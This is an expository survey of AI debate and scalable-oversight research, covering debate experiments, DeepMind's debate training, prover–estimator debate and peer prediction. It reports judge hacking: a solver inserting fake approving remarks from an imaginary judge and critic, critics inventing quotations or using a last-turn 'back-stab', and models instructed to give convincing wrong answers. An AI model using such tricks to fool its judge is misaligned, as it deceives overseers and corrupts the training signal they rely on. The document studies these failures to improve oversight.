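Elasky and colleagues come closest to explaining when debate helps. In their version of debate, a strong model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic (a second copy of the same model) decides whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. In their version of consultancy, the first model defends its solution without a critic. Neither the solver nor the critic has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, so this comparison of debate and consultancy is fairer than one in which the consultant must argue for falsehoods.

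The judges' score counts right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge that approves everything does badly. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It had no effect in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge nearly always worked through the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 82% of the time with consultancy and 31% with debate.

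Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but many of the other results fit the two conditions, a critic who knows more than the judge and a judge who checks the arguments. Khan and colleagues' debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Carro and colleagues' human readers mostly lacked facts that a debater could supply in a sentence, such as that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Most of the AI judges already knew those facts, so they had less to gain and could still be misled. Jiang and colleagues' weak judges had little hope of checking arguments about graduate-level science. A stronger judge was tested with only one pair of agents, and in that test debate did about three points better than the search for a crux.

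The positions that agents must defend also affect the results. Elasky and colleagues' critic can agree with a correct solution, but in the competitive debates that Jiang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues ran, one agent always had to defend a wrong answer, so the judge heard a strong model argue for it every time. Some of what these studies count as a benefit of cooperation may come from letting agents drop a bad answer.

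Finally, the results can depend on whether the judge is trained. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* builds on Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agents grew more capable, while debate held steady. When the judge had trained on the kind of arguments it would face, the two methods did about equally well. The number of rounds may matter more when the debaters are trained too. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals after the critic's first statement hardly changed the verdicts, but in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained its debaters, an extra rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge.

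## Training a model by debate against itself

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most of the experiments described so far used debaters that were already trained. Training requires a more reliable judge, because a model that faces the same judge thousands of times can learn which mistakes that judge makes. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task, and researchers call it judge hacking when the errors are the judge's.

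*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reports that training debaters did not make the judge significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the judge did become more accurate after a model practised debating against itself. Both projects used reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers and made debaters defend the wrong answer half of the time. These experiments could therefore show that a judge improved, but not that a model learned to give better answers.

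### One model in two roles

Zachary Kenton, who had found only small gains from debate in 2024, and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more favourable result in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a single model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts supply the reward for training another. Each debate works like this:

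1. The model, as solver, reasons in private and then writes out a solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, now with a critic's instructions, reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times, independently.
4. The solver's reward is r, the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

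If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging helps because a model's verdicts are partly random. If the judge accepts a certain solution 75% of the time, a reward based on one verdict is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.43, while the average of eight has a standard deviation of 0.15. But averaging doesn't reduce systematic errors. A trick that fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 0.9 on average, regardless of the number of verdicts.

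The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was "frozen", meaning it learned nothing during training. It could solve about 67% of the problems by itself, slightly more than the solver could at first, but the solver soon overtook it. Kenton and colleagues chose this pairing to resemble a future in which an older model supervises the training of its successor.

The researchers withheld the correct answers from the training and used them only to measure what the model had learned. They did this because debate is meant for tasks that have no answer key, such as summarising a very long document or doing open-ended research. A designer who has a key can reward right answers directly and doesn't need a judge.

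### The gap that debate closed

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with the judge but no critic, and separately with the answer key. The table gives the highest accuracy each version reached on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The answer key shows roughly how much the model could have learned from a perfect judge. Before rounding, the share of that gap which debate recovered is

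(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This figure is imprecise because the researchers trained only one model with the answer key. If that model's true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of the 95% interval, the same two-point gain would close about 66% of the gap. Debate probably raised the peak, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the reported probability of 99.9% is too high because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

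The more important difference came after the peak, when the solver's accuracy fell without a critic even though its reward kept rising. A designer with no answer key would see only the rising reward, mistake it for progress and train well past the best point. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, so the designer could stop late without losing much accuracy.

The reason for the difference was the judge's reliability. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Its formula is

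(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the number of right answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts and TN the number of wrong answers it rejects. An invented example shows how this number can fall as the reward rises. Suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right both early and late in training, but learns to make its wrong answers more convincing.

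| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Solver's average reward | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.72 | 0.33 |

In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

### Approving remarks from an absent critic

The solver that trained without a critic fooled the judge by writing comments into its solutions as if the judge or a critic had already approved them. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

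In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task was to count the possible orders for the letters typed after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 always came first after lunch, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 might already be done, or might arrive after the secretary had typed some of the older letters. If k of the first seven letters are still on the pile, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which makes 704 orders in all. The solver surrounded its mistake with approving remarks from an imaginary judge and critic, and the real judge accepted the answer, although a critic could have explained the error in two sentences.

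A wrong answer about letters does little harm, but in a post about the experiment, the DeepMind team worries about what else a model learns when it is rewarded for cheating. A coding agent rewarded for altering the tests it is supposed to pass may become more willing to ignore its users' intentions in general. The team hopes debate can prevent this by catching such behaviour before training rewards it.

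Some of debate's stability might come from slower learning. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value, and only half of the training examples were used to train the solver. Either change could delay judge hacking. However, when they matched solvers and critics from nearby stages of training, the solver stopped clearly improving about 40% of the way through and the critic at about 25%. The players seem to have reached a fairly stable state, with no sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues feared. Training a solver without a critic at the same reduced rate would show how much the slower learning contributed.

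### A critic that wins by writing more

The first attempts at debate failed because the judge favoured long arguments and there was no limit on length. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Opposed rewards did not prevent this. When the critic always earns close to 1, the solver earns close to 0 for right and wrong answers alike, so it has almost no way to learn which answers are better.

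Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing the critic more the further it went over. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning. All three limits produced similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic began using bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. The researchers now think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the designer restricts the players.

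A critic limited to a hundred words can still make a decisive objection. In one debate, the solver had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers and used a lower bound without checking that any such numbers could reach it. The critic pointed out that none could, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. The limit might leave too little room to explain a subtler error.

The critic's instructions, which called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm right solutions, did little to keep it honest. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack, because a critic gets no reward when its concession convinces the judge. The DeepMind team doesn't require the critic to be honest, and compares it to a lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible for one side. The team cares only whether the solver's first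 answer is right, since a developer would discard the rest of the debate after training. But the team also found critics writing in capitals and demanding that the judge rule against a "catastrophic" flaw, and acknowledges that this behaviour hardly inspires confidence.

The judge seems to limit the critic more than any lack of knowledge does. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train only the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

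### Weaker judges and instructions to deceive

To test debate with a weaker judge, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then rarely solve a problem by itself. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the hacking, and a rebuttal by the solver slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the solver nearly matched the accuracy it reached with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests, the rebuttal didn't help the normal judge because its verdicts were already reliable.

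The arguments themselves were worse. With the weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. When the solver was allowed a rebuttal, it used capital letters and made accusations of its own. The rebuttal round improved the verdicts and the solver's first answers, but it also trained the model to argue this way.

Kenton and colleagues then instructed the solver to give a convincing wrong answer. At first it did, sometimes clumsily, and in one case it wrote that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Training gradually overrode the instruction, probably because right answers were easier to defend than wrong ones, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, with or without a critic.

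The researchers also instructed the critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict every time. This critic kept inventing errors throughout training and made the judge less reliable, yet the solver's peak accuracy was again roughly normal. As the researchers say, these tests are mild because a model can drop an instruction more easily than an aim it acquired in earlier training. The rewards also overrode the instruction to be an honest broker, so they can undo good instructions as readily as bad ones.

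### Critics that reject right answers

In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with a weaker Llama model as the judge. In their longer debates, the critic spoke twice and had the last word. The solver's accuracy rose to a level between those reached by training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. But after the first 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers.

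The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, for example by calling a complete solution an inadequate proof. It had also learned a tactic that Wells and colleagues call a "back-stab", in which it agreed in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. When a copy of the stronger Qwen model served as the judge, the same problem developed more slowly.

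A solver can still learn from a judge that is wrong most of the time. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdict is then correct 42% of the time, but training still favours right solutions because they receive an average reward of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for wrong ones. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected every solution, the solver would stop learning, as in the DeepMind debates without word limits.

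Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate, under which the critic always gains when the judge rejects a solution, has no reason to be honest, and speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic heavily when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides submit final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the design robust or only lead to subtler failures. Their results come from one training run for each design, and they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

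Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments partly to the problems used. Wells and colleagues shortened the Qwen model's reasoning to leave room for improvement, because it could already solve most of the easier problems in their set. The length of the critiques may also matter, since Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens (pieces of words) per turn, several times the DeepMind limit. Neither team tested the other's rules on its own models, so the cause remains uncertain.

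### Whether the critic has to learn

Training both players costs more than training one, so designers would want to know whether an untrained critic is enough. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied this for the research group Arcadia Alignment in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Instead of training models, they imitated training by selecting the outputs that did best with the judge. Choosing the best of ten solutions, for instance, roughly shows how a solver would behave after learning to please that judge. The method takes over 50,000 model responses and about $500 per question, so they used only 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

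On the programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge scored highest reduced accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of question. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs. A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques were more useful for averaging the judge's scores than for finding the most damaging objection.

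One of their examples shows that selecting for persuasive critiques can reward false claims. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. In the weaker critique, the critic found no counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In the stronger one, the critic considered a centre with two neighbours and claimed that the true average was 4 while the formula gave 6, which brought the judge's estimate down to 0%. The true average is 5, because a random walk from the centre reaches one neighbour in one step and then needs four more on average to reach the other. The program was wrong, but the critic won with a false number, which the judge had no chance to check because it had to answer in one word.

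The DeepMind researchers reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary experiments, debate with a frozen critic did no better than using no critic. Perhaps the results differ because training can teach a solver a trick that works on every problem, while selecting among finished solutions cannot. Kenton and colleagues found that the solver's gains in reward carried over to new problems more fully when the reward came from a judge than when it came from the answer key. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from problem to problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a solver could learn a general trick that a frozen critic never learns to expose, whereas a critic trained alongside the solver can adapt.

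Other evidence for debate comes from verdicts measured before any training. In the three pairs of models where debate helped Elasky and colleagues' judges, it reduced the share of wrong solutions the judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the share of right ones they rejected. Reducing wrong approvals is more valuable for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The researchers also tried replacing the critic with a second independent advocate for the solution on programming problems, but this did not produce the same benefit.

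However, good verdicts at the start do not guarantee good training. The DeepMind judge got worse because the solver adapted to it, which a test with untrained models cannot reveal. Critics from the judge's own model family may also share its blind spots, a possibility raised in the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on Elasky and colleagues' experiments. The solver, critic and judge in the DeepMind experiment were all Gemini models.

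### From mathematics to questions without an answer key

Because the problems were mathematical, the researchers could withhold the answers and still measure what the model had learned. The DeepMind experiment therefore shows that a reward from a fallible judge can improve a model for a long time without an answer key. It does not show whether the judge would be as reliable on questions of taste or policy. The judge could solve two thirds of the problems by itself and could trace an objection to a line of algebra. If a critic says that an essay is shallow or a research plan unpromising, the judge may have nothing comparable to check and may be swayed more by a confident tone.

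Human judges' accuracy can vary widely with the material. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people who judged arguments about four short mystery stories were right 72% of the time on one story and 29% on another. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to do better, though the difficulty of the story limited how much this helped.

The mathematics problems were harder for debate in one respect than some open questions might be, because the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. The answer could still be right when a critic exposed a faulty step, so the judge might have to solve the whole problem to be sure. If a solution failed whenever any necessary step failed, the judge would need to check only the disputed step, as in Irving and colleagues' original argument. The scoring also missed cases where solvers reached the right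 answer by bad reasoning, which matters more when people want the reasoning itself.

Without an answer key, a designer would also have trouble telling a solver that hacks the judge from one that is improving, although the rewards alone would reveal a critic that wins on every problem. One precaution is to test the judge before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known tricks a model exploits when it trains against a given judge, so that developers can screen judges. Adding more judges may not be enough. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that a doubt shared by several judges turns into a refusal to answer in the model they train, and that combining the judges into a jury preserves it.

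The DeepMind team suggests training a small model with a small judge on open-ended tasks, and using a stronger model that takes no part in the training in place of the answer key. If the small judge's scores rose while the stronger model's fell, the designer would know that something had gone wrong. But if the small model learned a trick that also fooled the stronger model, both scores would rise, and the designer would need people to examine some of the answers closely to detect the trick.

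## Prover–estimator debate

In the DeepMind team's training debates, the critic helped by finding a faulty step and pointing it out. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which the opponent only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, without having to find the error.

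### A flaw that neither side can find

Some numbers are easy to recognise as composite but hard to factor. If p is a prime above 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, which shows that 91 is not prime without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which refines this idea, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. No comparably fast way to factor the product of two large random primes is publicly known.

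Suppose A claims that such a product is prime. A divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. B has run the test and knows that one of the ten claims is false, but B would have to factor the number to know which. If B guesses, it has a 10% chance of picking the interval that contains a factor. A then divides the interval B picked into ten again. After six rounds, the chance that B has guessed correctly every time is one in a million. Once B picks an interval without a factor, A is defending a true claim and wins. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, B could always tell which half had the wrong count.

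Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because B could explain to the judge why testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They had more trouble with the physics questions, and they give a general recipe for the dishonest arguments used there. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim the same way.

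A judge could refuse to believe any long argument of this kind, but honest arguments can look the same. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, a level of confidence they considered unreasonable.

An earlier design, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoids the problem by having the debater write out the full argument so that its opponent can examine every step. The honest side then needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is, so a person judging a debate about a legal contract might need to read only a few sentences. The drawback is how much the debater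 has to write. A programmer defending a code change, for example, would have to document every part of it in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

### The protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues want the debaters to expand only a small part of the argument. Agent A is the prover and agent B the estimator:

1. A answers a yes-or-no question, and B states the probability that the answer is yes.
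2. A splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it. A also says whether B's probability for the claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. B gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program draws a true-or-false value for each subclaim from B's probabilities and works out what these values imply for the claim.
5. A picks one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and the process repeats from the second step.
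6. When a claim is simple enough, a human judges it directly.

In each round, A receives

w × s × (v − p),

where p is B's earlier probability for the claim, and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The value of v comes from the program's draw or, in the last round, from the human. A sets s by its challenge: 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight w grows from round to round and reaches 1 in the last. B loses whatever A gains. A also gets a small opening reward, which is larger the more probability B's first estimate gives to A's answer.

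### One round with numbers

Suppose A claims that a change to the refund code is sound and offers three checks, any two of which would establish this. All three hold, and a human can confirm each one. Let the weights be 0.44 for the opening reward, 0.67 for the round in which B estimates the checks, and 1 for the human's verdict. The table gives A's average reward for three ways B might behave.

| B's estimates | Opening | Consistency | Human check | A's total |
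|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 100%, each check 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Code 40%, each check 100% | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Code 40%, each check 60% | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

In the second row, B's probabilities for the checks imply that the code is certainly sound, which contradicts its earlier estimate of 40%. A has said "too low" and gains 0.67 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.40. In the third row, B keeps its estimates consistent by giving a 40% chance that all three checks hold and a 60% chance that only one does. A picks any check, says "too low" again, and gains 0.40 when the human confirms that the check holds. B loses least when its estimates are accurate from the start.

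Now suppose the code has a bug, two of the three checks are false, and neither agent can tell which two. B gives the code a 0% chance of being sound and each check a 1/3 chance of being true. A gets no opening reward, and B's estimates are consistent. If A picks a check and says "too low", it gains 2/3 a third of the time and loses 1/3 the rest of the time, for an average of zero. A therefore earns 0.44 for an honest answer and nothing for an obfuscated one, even though B never finds the flaw.

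### A reward for calibrated belief

The estimator, B, does best by giving probabilities that the prover, A, cannot predictably beat, so it has to revise its beliefs as A presents new subclaims. B has no side to defend, unlike the advocates in the debates described earlier, who had to keep arguing for their answers or lose, even after privately changing their minds.

The payoff resembles the distance penalty described earlier, but under that penalty an agent that believed 60% did best to report 100%. Here, if the true chance is 60% and B reports 100%, A would say "too high" and B would lose 0.40 on average (before weighting). If B reports 60%, A gains nothing on average from either challenge.

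B also cannot gain by hiding an early mistake. In the table, B's penalty is the same whether it corrects the 40% estimate or defends it until the human check. If B had treated the checks as independent, defending the estimate would have brought a larger penalty than correcting it. But B has an incentive to be accurate only where A can notice errors. If A and B share a false belief, B can keep it without penalty until a human check contradicts it.

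### How the estimator keeps up

B may not be able to work out which subclaims are true, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to. B needs to give probabilities that are computationally indistinguishable from the truth to A, meaning that A cannot distinguish the two by more than a small margin using any test it has enough compute to run.

The proof builds such probabilities by repeated correction. Suppose B gives 80% to many subclaims about foreign currencies, but only 60% of them are true. If A can recognise these subclaims, it can say "too high" every time and gain 0.20 on average. Lowering B's probabilities a little in these cases shrinks A's advantage. Further corrections do the same for other patterns that A could exploit. Each correction brings B's probabilities closer to the truth, so the number of corrections is limited. At the end, A can gain no more than a margin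 δ from any pattern it can recognise.

The resulting B needs only moderately more computation than A if the number of subclaims per round, q, is small. The bound on B's size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Nobody could carry out the corrections, because each one requires knowing the true answers, so the proof shows that a suitable B exists but not how to train one.

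### Stability and the theorem

The design also has to reward honest provers, which requires stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρ × ε. For the three checks, ρ is 1.5. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If a conclusion depends on ten steps all being right, ρ is 10.

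Suppose A's honest argument has those ten steps, but the designer keeps the weights from the example with three checks. B can claim that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which lets it consistently put 0% on the conclusion and 90% on each step. Whichever step A picks, a human confirms it, and A gains only 0.10, compared with 0.44 if B had been honest, so B gains by lying. B should give the same answer when the argument is obfuscated and does have one hidden flaw.

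The designer can restore B's incentive to be honest by making the weight grow by a factor of ρ each round, but this makes the reward for an honest prover very small in a long, unstable debate. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds before the human check. With five rounds, ρᵈ is about 8 when ρ is 1.5 and 100,000 when ρ is 10.

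The main theorem has two parts. If A can answer every subclaim in its argument correctly and the argument is stable, A can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, however powerful B is. And whatever A does, some B that needs only moderately more computation can hold A's average reward to at most

c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where c is the share of questions that A answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as B gets more computation. In the example, an A that is always right earns at least 0.44, while one that is right on 75% of questions can be held to 0.33 plus the margin.

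Only the first part needs stability. If the argument is unstable, an honest prover may receive too little reward to be recognised, but lying still brings no advantage. The guarantee concerns averages over many questions, so an individual debate can still reward a wrong answer. It also depends on the order of play. A commits to a strategy and B then responds as well as it can, which leads to what game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. The order that works varies between games. In a related game, *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) finds that an equilibrium guarantees a reliable proof system if the verifier moves first, but not if the prover does.

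### Which arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the design to other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She had always thought the difficulty was recognising honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting both. The stability condition in that version excluded any argument in which every step must hold, such as a mathematical proof. The later version sketched above allows such arguments, but with rewards that may be too small to be useful.

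Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematics and prover–estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They also show that A can make an argument stable by supporting each claim with enough independent evidence and taking a majority vote. If five pieces of evidence are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time. But the protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent, and if a designer relies on this method, both safety and usefulness depend on that independence.

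If all five pieces of evidence rely on the same faulty source, voting adds no accuracy, just as with agents that always err together. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that checking the pieces one by one would not reveal the problem, because each is still right 95% of the time. Even with a correlation of only 0.01 between errors, any number of votes is worth no more than about 100 independent ones.

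In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that A, which chooses the subclaims, could also exploit human error by picking ones that people systematically misjudge. B would then lose either by disagreeing with the human or by contradicting its own earlier estimates. Irving agreed that systematic bias could break the method, and added that A and B must be the same model or similar ones, as in ordinary debate.

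Designs without an opponent can also depend on conditions like stability. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), a single AI proves its answer to a weak verifier, on the assumption that a small share of wrong intermediate answers would not change the result. Suppose errors in up to 5% of the intermediate answers would not change the conclusion. A false conclusion would then require errors in more than 5% of them, and 60 random checks would find at least one error about 95% of the time. The full method must also stop the AI from changing its answers once it knows which ones the verifier will check.

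Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, return the AI to a saved state before each question, so that its answer cannot depend on the other questions. In their test, the verifier typically consulted the source of answers about 76 times, even for a computation that used it 67 million times. The method fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere the verifier doesn't reset. It also relies on robustness to rule out false answers, whereas the prover–estimator theorem needs stability only to reward true ones.

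### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails* (AAAI Symposium Series, June 2026), Guan and Hou trained language models on a version of the protocol using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and estimator both started as the same Llama model with one billion parameters, and later experiments used versions with three and eight billion. Stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

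Training lasted up to 100 iterations for the smallest model. In each iteration, the researchers trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared error of its probabilities, measured against the stronger models' verdicts. Every fifth iteration, they used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for exposing bad estimates and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers. They also penalized the prover for moving far from the original model.

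Neither agent learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. The larger models did no better, although training the largest for 120 iterations took four days. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50%.

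The summary of *When Debate Fails* describes agents that settled into uninformative play or learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The results support the first description better than the second. The estimates stayed near 50%, which gives a judge almost no information, and the prover barely changed, so it cannot have learned to exploit the estimator. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

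### An equilibrium that training may not reach

Guan and Hou rightly don't regard their results as a refutation of the theorem. The theorem assumes that the prover can answer its own subclaims, that an honest argument is stable, and that the estimator responds nearly as well as it can. None of these assumptions held in the experiment. The game was also no longer zero-sum, because the estimator learned from verdicts on the subclaims instead of losing what the prover gained.

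Guan and Hou conclude instead that the protocol's incentives don't match what gradient-based training can learn, and they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment is too small to establish this. The prover had only about 20 updates in the 100-iteration run, one every five iterations. The debates were shallow, the judge's verdicts were noisy, and no test included a deliberately hidden flaw. Larger models trained for longer might fail too, but the experiment didn't test this. The DeepMind experiment shows that debate training can work with stronger models, though its debates had no chain of subclaims.

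A more informative experiment would start with claims whose truth a program can check. It would train the estimator alone until its probabilities were reliable, then train the prover against that fixed estimator, and then train the two together. Guan and Hou themselves recommend this order. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also advise updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always faces a nearly optimal response. Guan and Hou did this, but frequent updates help only if the estimator learns from them.

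There are also theoretical reasons to expect that training may not reach an equilibrium. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary debate between a proposer and a responder who don't know in advance which arguments will convince the judge. On each new question they see only the judge's verdict, not the right answer. A winning strategy may exist that the debaters can't find. Lechner and colleagues show that in some cases opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperating responder can raise an objection just to see how the judge reacts, but one that only wants to win may have no reason to.

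Mistakes by the judge make learning even harder. In standard online learning, where the learner is shown an answer after each guess, its error rate can eventually fall to about the error rate of those answers. Lechner and colleagues construct debates in which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least a constant multiple of d × k mistakes if the judge errs k times. If d is 10 and the judge is wrong on 1% of questions, the debaters could be wrong on something like 10%, and further training would not necessarily lower that rate.

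## Paying agents by their peers' reports or by their bets

Every debate described so far needs a judge, and the agents' rewards are only as reliable as the judge's verdicts. Some designs work without a judge: a designer can reward each agent by comparing its report with another agent's if nobody will ever learn the right answer, or let the agents bet on the answer if it will be known later.

### Scoring one report by another

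Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the peer-prediction method for settings such as academic reviewing, where raters give opinions that nobody can check. Each rater reports only what it observed. The system uses that report to forecast another rater's report, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

Take the earlier example in which half of all code changes are buggy and each agent's inspection is independently right 80% of the time, but with only two agents, A and B. If A finds a bug, there is an 80% chance that the bug is real, so B will also find one with probability

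0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The system therefore enters a forecast of the chance that B will report "bug", which is 68% if A reports "bug" and 32% if A reports "no bug". A's penalty is the Brier score of that forecast.

| What the agents do | A's expected penalty |
|---|---|
| Both report what they found | 0.218 |
| A reports the opposite of what it found, B is honest | 0.347 |
| Both always report "bug" | 0.102 |
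| A reports "no bug" while B always reports "bug" | 0.462 |
| Both report the opposite of what they found | 0.218 |

If B is honest, A does best by being honest too. But both agents giving the same answer every time is also an equilibrium, as it was with the earlier reward for matching the majority, and always saying "bug" cuts each agent's penalty by more than half. Two agents that lie about everything also do exactly as well as two honest ones.

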